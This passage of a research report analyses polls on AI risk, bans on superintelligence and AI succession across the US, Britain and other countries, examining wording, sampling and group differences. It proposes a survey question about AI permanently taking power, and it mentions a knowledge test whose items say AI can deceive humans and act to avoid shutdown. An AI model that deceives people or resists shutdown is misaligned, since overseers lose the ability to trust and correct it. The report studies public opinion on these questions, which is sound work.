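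Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support it found. That is plausible, but arguments alone had little effect in the other two surveys. Support was 60% in YouGov's version with a statement of opposition, between the levels in its other two versions. In AIMS, replacing the letter's argument with the critics' argument lowered support by three points.

The sample may have mattered more. Rethink Priorities recruited its 2,444 adults through the online platform Prolific. According to the Sentience Institute, Prolific users see less risk in AI than the people Ipsos recruits. AIMS relied on Ipsos and similar panels and found the most support. Rethink Priorities adjusted its results with multilevel regression and poststratification. This method estimates how answers vary with traits such as age, education and party, then predicts the national result from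 the number of people with each combination of traits. Like ordinary weighting, it can't correct for Prolific users being more relaxed about AI than other people with the same traits.

Question order could also have raised the AIMS figures. Respondents rated statements about AI causing human extinction in the same survey, and some may have done so before answering the pause questions.

Rethink Priorities' poll also produced a much larger discrepancy, on whether AI will do more good than harm. When Monmouth University asked this in January 2023, 9% expected more good, 46% equal amounts of both, and 41% more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48%, 19% and 31%. Its scale had more options, so people who leaned slightly one way no longer had to choose between a strong answer and the middle. That can't explain the whole difference, because even if all 27 points that left the middle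 had moved to "more good", that share would have reached only 36%.

Something else must account for the other 12 points or more. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine a machine with plans of its own. Differences in sample and date may also have contributed. Monmouth found 55% in favour of a federal agency for AI modelled on the one that approves medicines, while Rethink Priorities found 70% with almost the same question. Since the wording hardly changed, that 15-point gap suggests that not every difference between polls comes from wording.

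### Competition with China

Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll rejected all five versions of the argument about China. The version Vox quotes presented restricting AI models as the proposal and falling behind China as the drawback. Restriction might have received less support if the proposal had been to stay ahead of China and the drawback had been more dangerous models.

The questions may also explain why most of CBS's respondents in 2026 said the United States must develop AI faster than China. The institute had asked voters to weigh competition against safety, while CBS's article describes a belief about what the country needs. A person can believe that America needs to win and still oppose dropping safeguards to do it. The CBS respondents seem to have held a similar view, since they wanted slower development despite their concern about China.

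The Maryland survey offers more direct evidence that people can take the argument seriously without acting on it. Respondents considered a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. One argument against it was that limits on America and its allies could advantage enemies who used such weapons. The Program for Public Consultation reports that 60% to 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74% favoured the treaty. For each argument, at least 34% must have found it convincing and still favoured the treaty. A treaty should be easier to support than the institute's proposal, because it would also bind other countries that signed it.

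Mentioning China doesn't seem to have increased support for speed in the two-choice polls of 2025. The Fox News question presented rapid advancement as a way to stay ahead of countries like China, and Balara reports that 20% chose that option. The Axios Harris question gave no such reason, and 23% chose speed. But the Harris poll paired speed with errors, which probably reduced its appeal. Fox also described the careful approach as managing risks to the United States, so respondents could see both options as serving the country.

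### Moral wording

The Wisconsin survey asked whether creating AI is wrong, a question closer to the successionist debate than most policy questions are. Respondents rated several moral statements on a seven-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The table combines the three degrees of agreement into one figure and the three degrees of disagreement into another.

| Statement, closely paraphrased | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
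|---|---|---|---|
| Creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Given the potential benefits, not creating AI would be irresponsible | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 26.7% | 29.6% | 43.8% |

The 49.5% who disagreed with the first statement did not necessarily approve of creating AI. Many respondents also disagreed that humanity has an obligation to use it. People seem reluctant to accept strong moral claims in either direction, and here that reluctance evidently outweighed any tendency to agree with survey statements.

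The phrase "regardless of the potential benefits" also excludes some opponents. Someone who thinks creating AI is wrong because its harms outweigh its benefits should disagree with the statement, since their view depends on the benefits. The 26.5% who agreed is therefore closer to the share of people who think no benefit could justify AI. A question asking whether AI succession would be wrong "regardless of how good the successor is" would have the same problem, because many opponents of succession might object only to the successors they expect companies to build.

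Eom and colleagues report percentages of all respondents, 49.5% of whom reject the idea that creating AI is wrong. Leaving out neutral answers, as AIMS leaves out people with no opinion, would raise that figure to 65%. The same result could therefore be reported as "two-thirds reject the idea that creating AI is wrong" or "half of Americans won't say that creating AI is acceptable". The Annenberg Public Policy Center keeps "don't know", "not sure" and refusals in its percentages, which shows how many people are undecided.

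More people agree with moral criticism of AI when it describes consequences. In the Wisconsin survey, 59.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should not be crossed. At least 33% of respondents must have agreed with this statement but not with the statement that creating AI is wrong. They may think that people will misuse AI, and blame those people rather than its inventors.

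A single word can change the result if it changes which beings respondents have in mind. In one wave of the main AIMS survey, 59% supported welfare standards to protect sentient AI. Support was 43% in the 2023 supplement, which left out "sentient". Part of the difference may come from the surrounding survey, because the main survey presented AI as a moral subject and the supplement presented it mainly as a safety problem. Even so, a poll on AI succession would probably get different answers depending on whether it described the successors as conscious.

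### A model question on AI succession

A question that measures acceptance of AI succession without these faults could read as follows. Each respondent would see one of the two alternatives in each pair of brackets.

> Imagine a future in which AI systems make all the important decisions about where civilisation goes, and people can no longer take that power back. The change was peaceful, and nobody was killed or hurt. The AI systems preserve human knowledge and culture. [Humans still exist and live comfortably. / Over many generations people chose to have fewer children, and no humans are left.] The AI systems [have / do not have] feelings and experiences of their own. Would you find this future acceptable or unacceptable?
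>
> *Completely acceptable; mostly acceptable; mostly unacceptable; completely unacceptable; not sure.*

Asking people to "imagine" that AI takes over lets them say whether they would accept it, even if they think it will never happen. Asking for a forecast would confuse the results, because forecasts depend heavily on the period in question. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of respondents thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years.

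The question describes succession instead of naming it because "replace" could suggest lost jobs and "superhuman" could suggest either a miracle or a threat. It specifies that the loss of power is permanent because people might accept letting AI run things if they could change their minds later.

A question that specifies a peaceful handover and the survival of human culture describes the future successionists defend. If most people rejected even this future, opponents could cite the result without worrying that respondents had pictured a massacre. Majority support would show acceptance only of this gentle kind of succession, which many people consider unlikely. Some respondents will picture violence whatever the question says, so the pollster should ask afterwards what they had in mind.

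Random assignment to the bracketed versions would show whether people object to losing power, to human extinction or to successors without inner lives. With 2,000 respondents, about 500 would see each of the four combinations. The pollster would measure the effect of extinction by comparing the 1,000 who read that humans still exist with the 1,000 who read that none are left. The margin of error on that difference would be about ±4.4 points for a simple random sample, or ±5.7 with Annenberg's design effect. The sample should be probability-based, since the Prolific comparison suggests that weighting can't fully correct for who volunteers.

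The question names both "acceptable" and "unacceptable", so respondents have no statement to agree with. Half the sample should see the answers in reverse order, in case people favour whichever comes first. It isn't clear what a neutral midpoint, "neither acceptable nor unacceptable", would mean. A "not sure" option is necessary, and those answers should stay in the published percentages.

The question omits China, AI companies and expert opinion because each could influence answers for reasons unrelated to succession. For the same reason, it should come before any other questions about AI. Pollsters should ask about policy in a separate question afterwards, with options that include a permanent ban, a prohibition until superintelligence is proven safe, strict regulation and no new restrictions. Respondents who find succession unacceptable might still disagree about which of these would prevent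 it.

Few people will have thought about this future before, and Rethink Priorities warns that questions on unfamiliar subjects can produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. A pollster could test how firm the answers are by having respondents read the best arguments for and against succession and then answer again. Supporters of each side would review the arguments beforehand, as in the Maryland survey. If many respondents switched sides, the first result would be a poor guide to what the public would think after a real debate.

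## Differences by party, age and knowledge

Most groups of Americans lean towards caution about AI, some much more than others. Party differences attract the most attention because a bill in Congress usually needs votes from both parties, and journalists can truthfully describe many of the results as either agreement or division.

### Democrats and Republicans

The table compares the main party results. The party figures for AP-NORC's September poll come from *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026), and those for the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence come from Common Dreams. The extinction figures come from an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A minus sign means that more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer.

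| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | — | 54% | 22 |
| Prefers the human-control vision (Statement A) | Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 89% (Harris voters) | — | 73% (Trump voters) | 16 |
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 40% | 34% | 24% | 16 |
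| Supports the Sanders–Casar bill | Data for Progress, September 2026 | 72% | 70% | 63% | 9 |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | — | 77% | 5 |
| Guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 88% | 86% | 83% | 5 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 84% | — | 83% | 1 |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 61% | — | 72% | −11 |

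Except on extinction, majorities in both parties gave the answer shown, but some of the gaps between them are too large to be chance. AP-NORC's 22-point gap, for example, has a margin of error of about ±6.4 points, calculated from its subgroup margins. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times reports both the agreement and the gap, opening with worries that "cross party lines" and later saying that only about half of Republicans share the Democrats' worry about speed.

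The word "bipartisan" is misleading when one party's majority is thin. In AP-NORC's poll, 54% of Republicans said "too fast", with a margin of error of ±4.7 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 49% to 59%. Republicans were also nearly twice as likely as Democrats not to say "too fast", at 46% against 24%.

Only 14% of Trump voters in FLI's poll preferred the fast, lightly regulated approach, so the term "partisan divide" is misleading if it suggests that Republicans want the opposite of what Democrats want. The parties did differ in the ABC poll, though narrowly: 63% of Democrats called AI bad for society, while Republicans called it good by 51% to 47%.

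The AI Policy Institute describes party differences as "negligible", which fits its questions about control but not the whole survey. Republicans were more likely to support export controls and national-security testing of the most capable models (65% to 56%), and Democrats were more likely to support government-led safety standards (67% to 61%). Among Republicans, support for government-led standards and for coordinating standards with allies (49%) fell short of 65%, although the institute writes that every oversight measure it tested cleared that level.

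Even the small gaps between the parties are uncertain. The institute interviewed about 339 Republicans, but its reported margin of error is what a random sample of about 183 would give. If it interviewed a similar number of Democrats, the margin of error on the five-point gap over the off switch is about ±7 points, so the real gap could be zero or 12 points. The size of any gap is also limited when more than four in five people agree on a question.

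The question's wording may also affect the party gap. In the institute's June report, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal review process before release. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports an institute poll from about the same time in which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported one. Overall support in that poll was 68%, the same as for another question in the June report. That question compared the review with the one for new drugs and offered a lighter-touch approach as the alternative. If the newspaper was reporting that question, the party gap among the same voters was two points with one wording and 12 with the other.

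### Whether the gap has grown since 2023

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023, but by 2025 the two were about equally worried. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether people are more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. According to its *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 46% of Democrats and about 59% of Republicans were more concerned in 2023. By June 2025, the share had risen to 51% among Democrats and fallen to 50% among Republicans.

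Answers to questions about danger to humanity follow a similar course. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, conducted in July 2023 (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023), 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence (The Hill, *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*). In April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten humanity's future (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). The ABC poll found a 16-point gap on extinction 18 months later. A "high risk" is a much stronger claim than an eventual threat, so the size of the change is uncertain, but its direction matches Pew's.

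*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024), a daily survey of 11 new Prolific users, helps to date the reversal. It asks how far respondents agree with "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and 8,551 people answered between April 2024 and May 2026. Average support has been higher among Republicans than among Democrats since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

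Jones suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* is consistent with this, reporting that by February 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. If Jones is right, the gap could reverse again after a Democratic victory. But many other things changed after the election, including AI itself, so timing alone can't show what caused the shift.

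Democrats were already more supportive of regulation than Republicans in September 2023, when VPA (2023), a policy group at Vanderbilt University, found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported a federal agency to regulate AI. In July 2026, the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put national support for a new AI agency at 85% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. The gap shrank from 22 points to six, but the 2026 question described what the agency would do, including anticipating problems and defining best practices, which may have reassured some Republicans. The polls therefore don't establish that the parties have converged, and they give no sign that the gap has widened.

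Eichen and colleagues found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favoured strict regulation. Party had no significant effect once they accounted for ideology, age, education and other traits. But most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, so accounting for ideology removes much of what people mean by a party difference.

### Naming a politician or party

When a question names a politician, some respondents may be judging that person instead of the policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is the best available example. AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's* reports that 69% of voters supported the order, including 64% of Republicans. Ipsos' *There’s strong bipartisan support for Biden’s executive order on AI* found that more than 70% of respondents in both parties supported developing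 standards to test that AI systems are safe. Biden's name may have reduced Republican support for the order, but so may its many provisions beyond safety testing.

The order's association with Biden seems to have mattered more by the 2024 campaign. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) reports that 43% of Republicans favoured repealing the order, 20 points more than among Democrats. But only 3% of Trump voters wanted to eliminate regulations entirely, so most Republicans who favoured repeal apparently still wanted some rules for AI.

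A pollster could isolate the effect of a party's name by showing it to a random half of the sample and leaving it out for the rest. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) came close to this. Some respondents read about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively and others read about Republican candidates doing so, and the researchers then measured support for a moratorium on powerful AI. But both versions described deceit by the party they named, so the effect of the name can't be separated from the effect of the accusation.

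Common Dreams doesn't say whether Data for Progress named Sanders or Casar when it asked about their bill. If it did, the 63% support among Republicans for a bill from two prominent progressives is impressive. If it didn't, that support might fall once Republicans learned who wrote the bill. AP-NORC asked about Donald Trump's performance earlier in its interview, which could have made respondents think as partisans and widened the party gap on the pace of AI.

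### Age and sex

In AP-NORC's September poll, people under 30 were more likely than those aged 60 or over to say AI was developing too fast (70% against 60%). FLI's 2025 survey seems to contradict this. Bryson Gillette reports that the adults who were "bought in" to superhuman AI, meaning they were content for companies to develop it, skewed young and male, with 39% aged 18 to 34 and 66% men.

AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI's current development, while Bryson Gillette asked about a technology that most respondents thought did not yet exist. A student could resent chatbots in the classroom and feel that AI is spreading too quickly, yet like the idea of a future system that cures diseases. Pointer writes that 70% of under-30s think the technology "should be slowed", but they had said that it was developing too fast and were not asked what to do about it.

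Bryson Gillette's 39% is the share of bought-in adults who are young, not the share of young adults who are bought in. Since 16% of the sample was bought in, young people in that group made up about 6% of all adults. If people aged 18 to 34 are three in ten adults, about a fifth of them were bought in. By the same arithmetic, about 21% of men and 11% of women were bought in.

Age differences in concern about AI can change quickly. The table, based on Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*, gives the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

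| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups fell from 19 points in 2023 to four in 2026. At least on this question, worry about AI is no longer mainly an older person's attitude.

Other recent polls differ even on which age group is more worried. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The ABC poll asked a different question and found the opposite pattern: 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Two Fox News reports also conflict. *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* reports that voters under 30 were more likely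 than those 65 and over to want slower development, while *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that the older group was more likely to say the use of AI was moving too fast.

How respondents were recruited may explain part of this. AP-NORC and Ipsos, which ran the ABC poll, used randomly recruited panels, and both found young people more negative. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in web panels, whose younger members may be unusually comfortable with technology. But Jones also relied on volunteers and found more support for AI among older respondents, so the type of sample can't fully explain the differences.

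Sex differences are much more consistent. In the institute's poll, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people about the future development of AI and found that 48% of men and 40% of women were optimistic. Both Fox polls, Jones and Rethink Priorities also found women more cautious, though their questions differed.

Neither age nor sex reverses the majorities in favor of keeping AI under control. Among the youngest voters polled by the AI Policy Institute, 74% wanted a guaranteed off switch and 77% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control. Only 50% preferred compulsory government review to a voluntary process, compared with 65% of all voters.

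### Knowledge of AI and work in the field

FLI's 2025 survey tested respondents' knowledge of AI, which helps assess whether public opposition to superintelligence comes from ignorance, as people sometimes claim. Respondents said when AI would have each of 16 abilities, with answers ranging from "already can" to "never". Bryson Gillette counted each respondent's correct answers and divided respondents into three groups by score.

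| Result | High score (12–16 right) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Solving scientific challenges is a good reason to develop it | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Never develop it, or only once safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Bought in to developing it | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| Somebody will develop it | 77% | 66% | 54% |

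High scorers were 31 points more likely than low scorers to call extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI. This is evidence against the idea that opposition comes mainly from people who don't know what AI can do. But the score measures awareness of current abilities, so someone could score well without understanding how AI works or whether superintelligence is possible.

The test also overlaps with the attitude it is supposed to explain. To get full marks, respondents had to say that AI could already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who have read about such behaviour are likely both to score higher and to be more worried. Removing these two items and regrouping respondents by their new scores would show how much of the 31-point difference the items explain.

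Some low scorers may have been unsure about everything. They were less likely than high scorers to accept most of the arguments for superhuman AI as well as those against it. But the gap was only 10 points for the argument about solving scientific challenges, so uncertainty probably doesn't explain all of the gap on extinction. High scorers were also older and better educated than average, while 78% of low scorers had no college degree. Bryson Gillette doesn't report whether the pattern holds among people of the same age and education.

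People who consider themselves knowledgeable gave different answers from those who scored well. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among respondents who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, and 39% among both daily AI users and low scorers. Self-described experts were also more likely than average to think that something would prevent superhuman AI (36% against 23%), whereas high scorers were less likely (15%). Katherine Ognyanova, a researcher on the Rutgers survey, said that using AI appears to raise confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge".

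Support for unrestricted development was highest, at 52%, among people who work in AI or machine learning. They may understand the technology better than the public does, but they also chose the field and earn their living from it. Heavily regulated development was still their most popular approach, so some of them must have supported both. Pew found a similar gap on employment, with 73% of AI experts expecting AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public (The Next Web, 2026).

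### Small groups and wide margins

The 52% figure for AI workers is probably very imprecise, because few people in a national sample do that job. Bryson Gillette doesn't say how many it surveyed. If there were 60, or 3% of the sample, the margin of error would be nearly ±13 points even before accounting for weighting, and the true figure could be from 39% to 65%.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, so a group a quarter the size of the full sample has about twice the margin. AP-NORC (2026) reports a margin of ±3.8 points for all 1,117 adults in its May poll and ±8.7 for the 219 independents and others.

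Splitting a sample many ways also produces false differences. If a pollster compared 20 groups that all held the same views as everyone else, about one would appear to differ at the usual 95% confidence level. Bryson Gillette lists the five groups most likely to support unrestricted development. Small groups can top such a list by chance because their results vary the most.

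## Differences between countries

Pollsters have asked about superintelligence much less often outside the United States. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* sorts 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries into 37 topics. It lists five questions about banning superintelligence, all from one country, and 12 about superintelligence and loss of control, from ten countries. AI succession is not one of the topics. The inventory is incomplete, since pollsters have asked about bans in both the United States and Britain, but it gives a fair idea of how little data there is for comparing countries.

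### Britain

In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults online for the campaign group ControlAI. The table combines figures from ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) and Perrigo's Time magazine article *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025). Neither source gives the share who opposed each measure.

| Measure, closely paraphrased | Support |
|---|---|
| Require developers to prove that AI systems are safe before release | 87% |
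| Prohibit AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| Give the UK's AI Safety Institute the powers of a regulator | 74% |
| Halt the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| Prohibit AI that could make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% |
| Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |

In Britain, YouGov found support for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI close to the 63% that the AIMS survey found for a similar ban in the United States. The AIMS figure excludes people with no opinion. If YouGov's figure includes them, support among people with an opinion was higher in Britain than in the United States.

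At least 27% of the British respondents supported a law requiring proof of safety without supporting the prohibition on smarter-than-human AI. At least 15% supported prohibiting AI that could escape but did not support prohibiting smarter-than-human AI. They may worry less about how intelligent a system is than about whether anyone can contain it. The 73% is hard to interpret because someone who wants superintelligence built slowly could also want to halt its "quick" development.

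An earlier YouGov poll in Britain had similar results. According to PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, 74% thought the government should prevent anyone from quickly creating superhuman AI, and over 60% supported a treaty banning superintelligence globally. British opinion hardly changed between the two polls if the questions were as similar as they appear in these summaries.

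Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that the public wants systems that help people, "not systems that replace them". None of the reported questions was about replacement, and many Britons would probably take the word to refer to jobs. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that six in ten people in the UK think AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates.

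In a Public First survey, 21% of UK adults said that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. The other 79% presumably include people who were unsure as well as those opposed. In the same survey, 40% said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence, so many respondents were probably giving a first reaction. A separate Public First report found that 65% of people in Britain thought AI much smarter than humans was possible.

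*UK Compass*, a report by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, used a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults in December 2025. It found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. An earlier series of surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found 62% support for regulation in 2023 and 72% in 2024–25, which is reasonable evidence that support grew by about ten points. *UK Compass* presents its 85% as a continuation of a steady rise and says the trend does not depend on how pollsters ask the question. But the jump to 85% could easily come from its new question, which offered voluntary guidelines as the only alternative.

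### Australia and Canada

Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports on an online survey of 2,010 adults in January 2026. Respondents rated their concern about 17 possible harms, and 68% were very or moderately concerned about "the risk of AI becoming conscious, and surpassing our ability to control it". This harm ranked sixteenth, while misinformation and criminal misuse ranked highest, at 84% each. The item combines consciousness with loss of control, so respondents who feared losing control of an AI that wasn't conscious had no exact answer to give.

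About two-thirds of Australians expressed concern about losing control of AI when the pollster raised it. But when respondents described AI's biggest risk in their own words earlier in the survey, only 10% mentioned loss of control or AI that pursues the wrong goals, while 22% mentioned jobs.

As in the American polls, a middle option made a large difference. When Australians could choose between strict rules, minimal rules and a balanced approach, 36% chose strict rules and 53% chose balance. The pollster then asked those who chose balance which way they leaned. Counting those leanings, 69% favoured strict rules and 22% minimal ones. Only the 69% figure would be comparable with a result from a foreign poll that offered two options.

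The Canadian evidence is mostly about ordinary regulation, and neither of the two poll questions described here asked about superintelligence. The polling company Leger surveyed 1,518 people online in August 2025, and 85% agreed that governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use, according to iNFOnews' *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI*. The wording probably raised that figure, since few people would argue against ethical and safe use. Wealth Professional's *Canadians back tougher AI oversight but doubt governments can keep pace* reports another survey, in which seven in ten wanted the federal government to be careful about adopting AI in its own work and 20% wanted it to move more aggressively.

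Nearly the same share of respondents in three English-speaking countries said AI was moving or developing too fast: 63% in the Australian survey, 65% in *UK Compass* and 64% in AP-NORC's American poll of September 2026.

### Surveys that cover several countries

The *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* is the most useful international survey on the subject and one of the oldest. The polling company Deltapoll conducted it in October 2023 for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, interviewing between 1,090 and 1,164 adults online in each of nine countries. The report gives the highest and lowest results for several questions.

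The share of respondents who agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, a gap far too large to be chance in samples of this size. In nearly every country, more than half of respondents were worried about humans losing control of AI. Most respondents in every country agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore.

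Like the American questions about extinction and control, these don't show whether respondents would accept AI succession or want a ban.

A paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues describes newer YouGov results from 12 Western countries. In late 2025, respondents chose which mattered more: governments putting effective regulations in place, even if this slowed AI down, or companies being able to develop technology such as AI freely, even if this meant less regulation. The table shows six of the countries, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

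| Country | Effective regulation | Free development | Preferred regulation, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% | 8% | 91% |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | 88% |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 82% |
| United States | 71% | 14% | 84% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 76% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 73% |

A majority in every country preferred regulation. Part of the 23-point gap between Britain and Romania arises because 25% of the Romanian sample chose neither side, compared with 14% of the British sample. Excluding these respondents from both samples reduces the gap to about 17 points.

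In the summer of 2025 YouGov also asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. On average 61% picked nuclear war, 40% climate change, 14% the bees dying out and 13% robots or AI. English and colleagues conclude that people seem unlikely to regard AI as an existential threat. That goes too far, because a respondent who considered AI the fourth most likely cause had no way to say so. The answers show that people think of other dangers first, which is compatible with the Deltapoll results.

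Two other projects are broad but provide little information about bans. The Seismic Foundation, which studies which groups might take civic action on AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its main finding is that people expect AI to worsen almost everything they care about. *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an exception for preventing pandemics, where respondents expected AI to do the most good. Neither finding is about superintelligence.

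The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs a series of surveys on AI called Global Dialogues. The first pilot surveyed 1,200 people in 68 countries and eight languages. In a round about AI agents, which act on a person's behalf, nearly half of participants said AI should face stricter rules than ordinary apps. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* adds that participants valued convenience but didn't want to give up control for it. This is some evidence that the wish for control isn't limited to Western countries.

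The Global Dialogues surveys can't show which countries most want AI to replace or surpass humanity. The eighth round, described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries, an average of about 16 per country. Even if those 16 were a random sample, the margin of error for one country would be around ±25 percentage points.

### General feelings about AI

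Larger surveys compare dozens of countries, but the results below measure general concern, excitement or trust, not views on AI succession or on banning superintelligence.

Pew Research Center's 2025 survey covered 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally, as New Space Economy reports. Those more excited than concerned were not the largest group in any country. Ipsos (2026) found in its latest AI Monitor that almost equal numbers of people said AI made them excited and said it made them nervous, and that many said both.

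Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on these two series and on a global study of trust in AI by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It concludes that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, while North America and Europe are more sceptical.

Optimism about AI is a poor predictor of whether people want governments to regulate it. In YouGov's 2025 data, Spaniards thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks by 49% to 18%, whereas Americans thought the risks outweighed the benefits by 36% to 25%. Yet 73% of Spaniards and 71% of Americans preferred effective regulation to free development. People who expect a lot from AI may want rules because they expect to use it.

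### Why national results are hard to compare

Poll questions about AI can be difficult to translate. "Superintelligence" has no settled everyday meaning even in English. In French and German, "super" is also a casual word for "great", so a literal translation could sound slightly like praise. Translators of the extinction statement in the Deltapoll survey have to find equivalents for "mitigating" and "societal-scale risks" that people without a degree will understand. Pollsters can check for such problems by asking a second translator to turn the question back into English.

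The samples also differ. Where many people rarely or never use the internet, an online survey over-represents city dwellers and graduates, who tend to feel differently about AI from the rest of the population. In the Australian survey, 46% of all respondents said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 33% said the opposite. Among respondents living in cities, 38% said the risks were greater and 49% said the benefits were.

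British results follow the same pattern. *UK Compass* found that 30% of people in large urban areas were excited about AI, compared with 14% in rural areas. It also found that 25% of graduates were excited, compared with 15% of people who had left education early. Pew's survey shows that heavy internet users have also heard more about AI. In Poland, 68% of people who were online almost constantly had heard a lot about it, compared with 26% of less frequent users. Online surveys in India or Indonesia may therefore overstate the public's enthusiasm for AI, because the people they reach may be more enthusiastic than the rest of the population.

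Even a single company's survey may cover different age groups in different countries. In a 30-country survey, Ipsos (2023) interviewed people aged 18 and over in India. Elsewhere it interviewed nobody over 74, and the minimum age was 16 in most countries and 21 in Indonesia and Singapore. Ipsos also used a different survey platform in India. These differences probably shift results by only a few points, but that is often enough to change how countries rank.

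People in some countries may also be more willing to agree with a statement, or to give an opinion at all. In the Deltapoll survey, no more than 13% of respondents in any country disagreed that preventing extinction should be a global priority, so at least 47% of Germans and 31% of South Koreans neither agreed nor disagreed. Among those who gave an opinion, at least 75% of Germans and 81% of South Koreans agreed. The 16-point gap in agreement between the two countries could mostly reflect how many people were willing to give an opinion.

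Chinese authorities restrict political surveys, and a question about whether AI should take power from human governments is political. Pollsters might have to omit or soften it, and respondents might hesitate to answer frankly. Questions about whether AI is useful or exciting are safer to ask, so published polls from China may provide better evidence on those topics than on whether the public accepts AI replacing or surpassing humanity.

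### Would Asian publics accept what Western publics reject?

Southeast Asians are the most optimistic about AI, which might suggest that Asian publics would accept an AI successor. The Deltapoll survey offers some support for this. In Singapore and South Korea, the largest group of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, whereas in the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Germany the largest group thought the reverse.

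But the same survey contains the best evidence against the inference. South Koreans, who saw more benefits than risks, were also the most likely to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Singaporeans also saw more benefits than risks, and they tied with the British for the strongest support for independent testing. The Japanese were more pessimistic about AI and supported testing the least. The largest group of Italians also saw more benefits than risks, so the division doesn't run neatly between Asia and the West.

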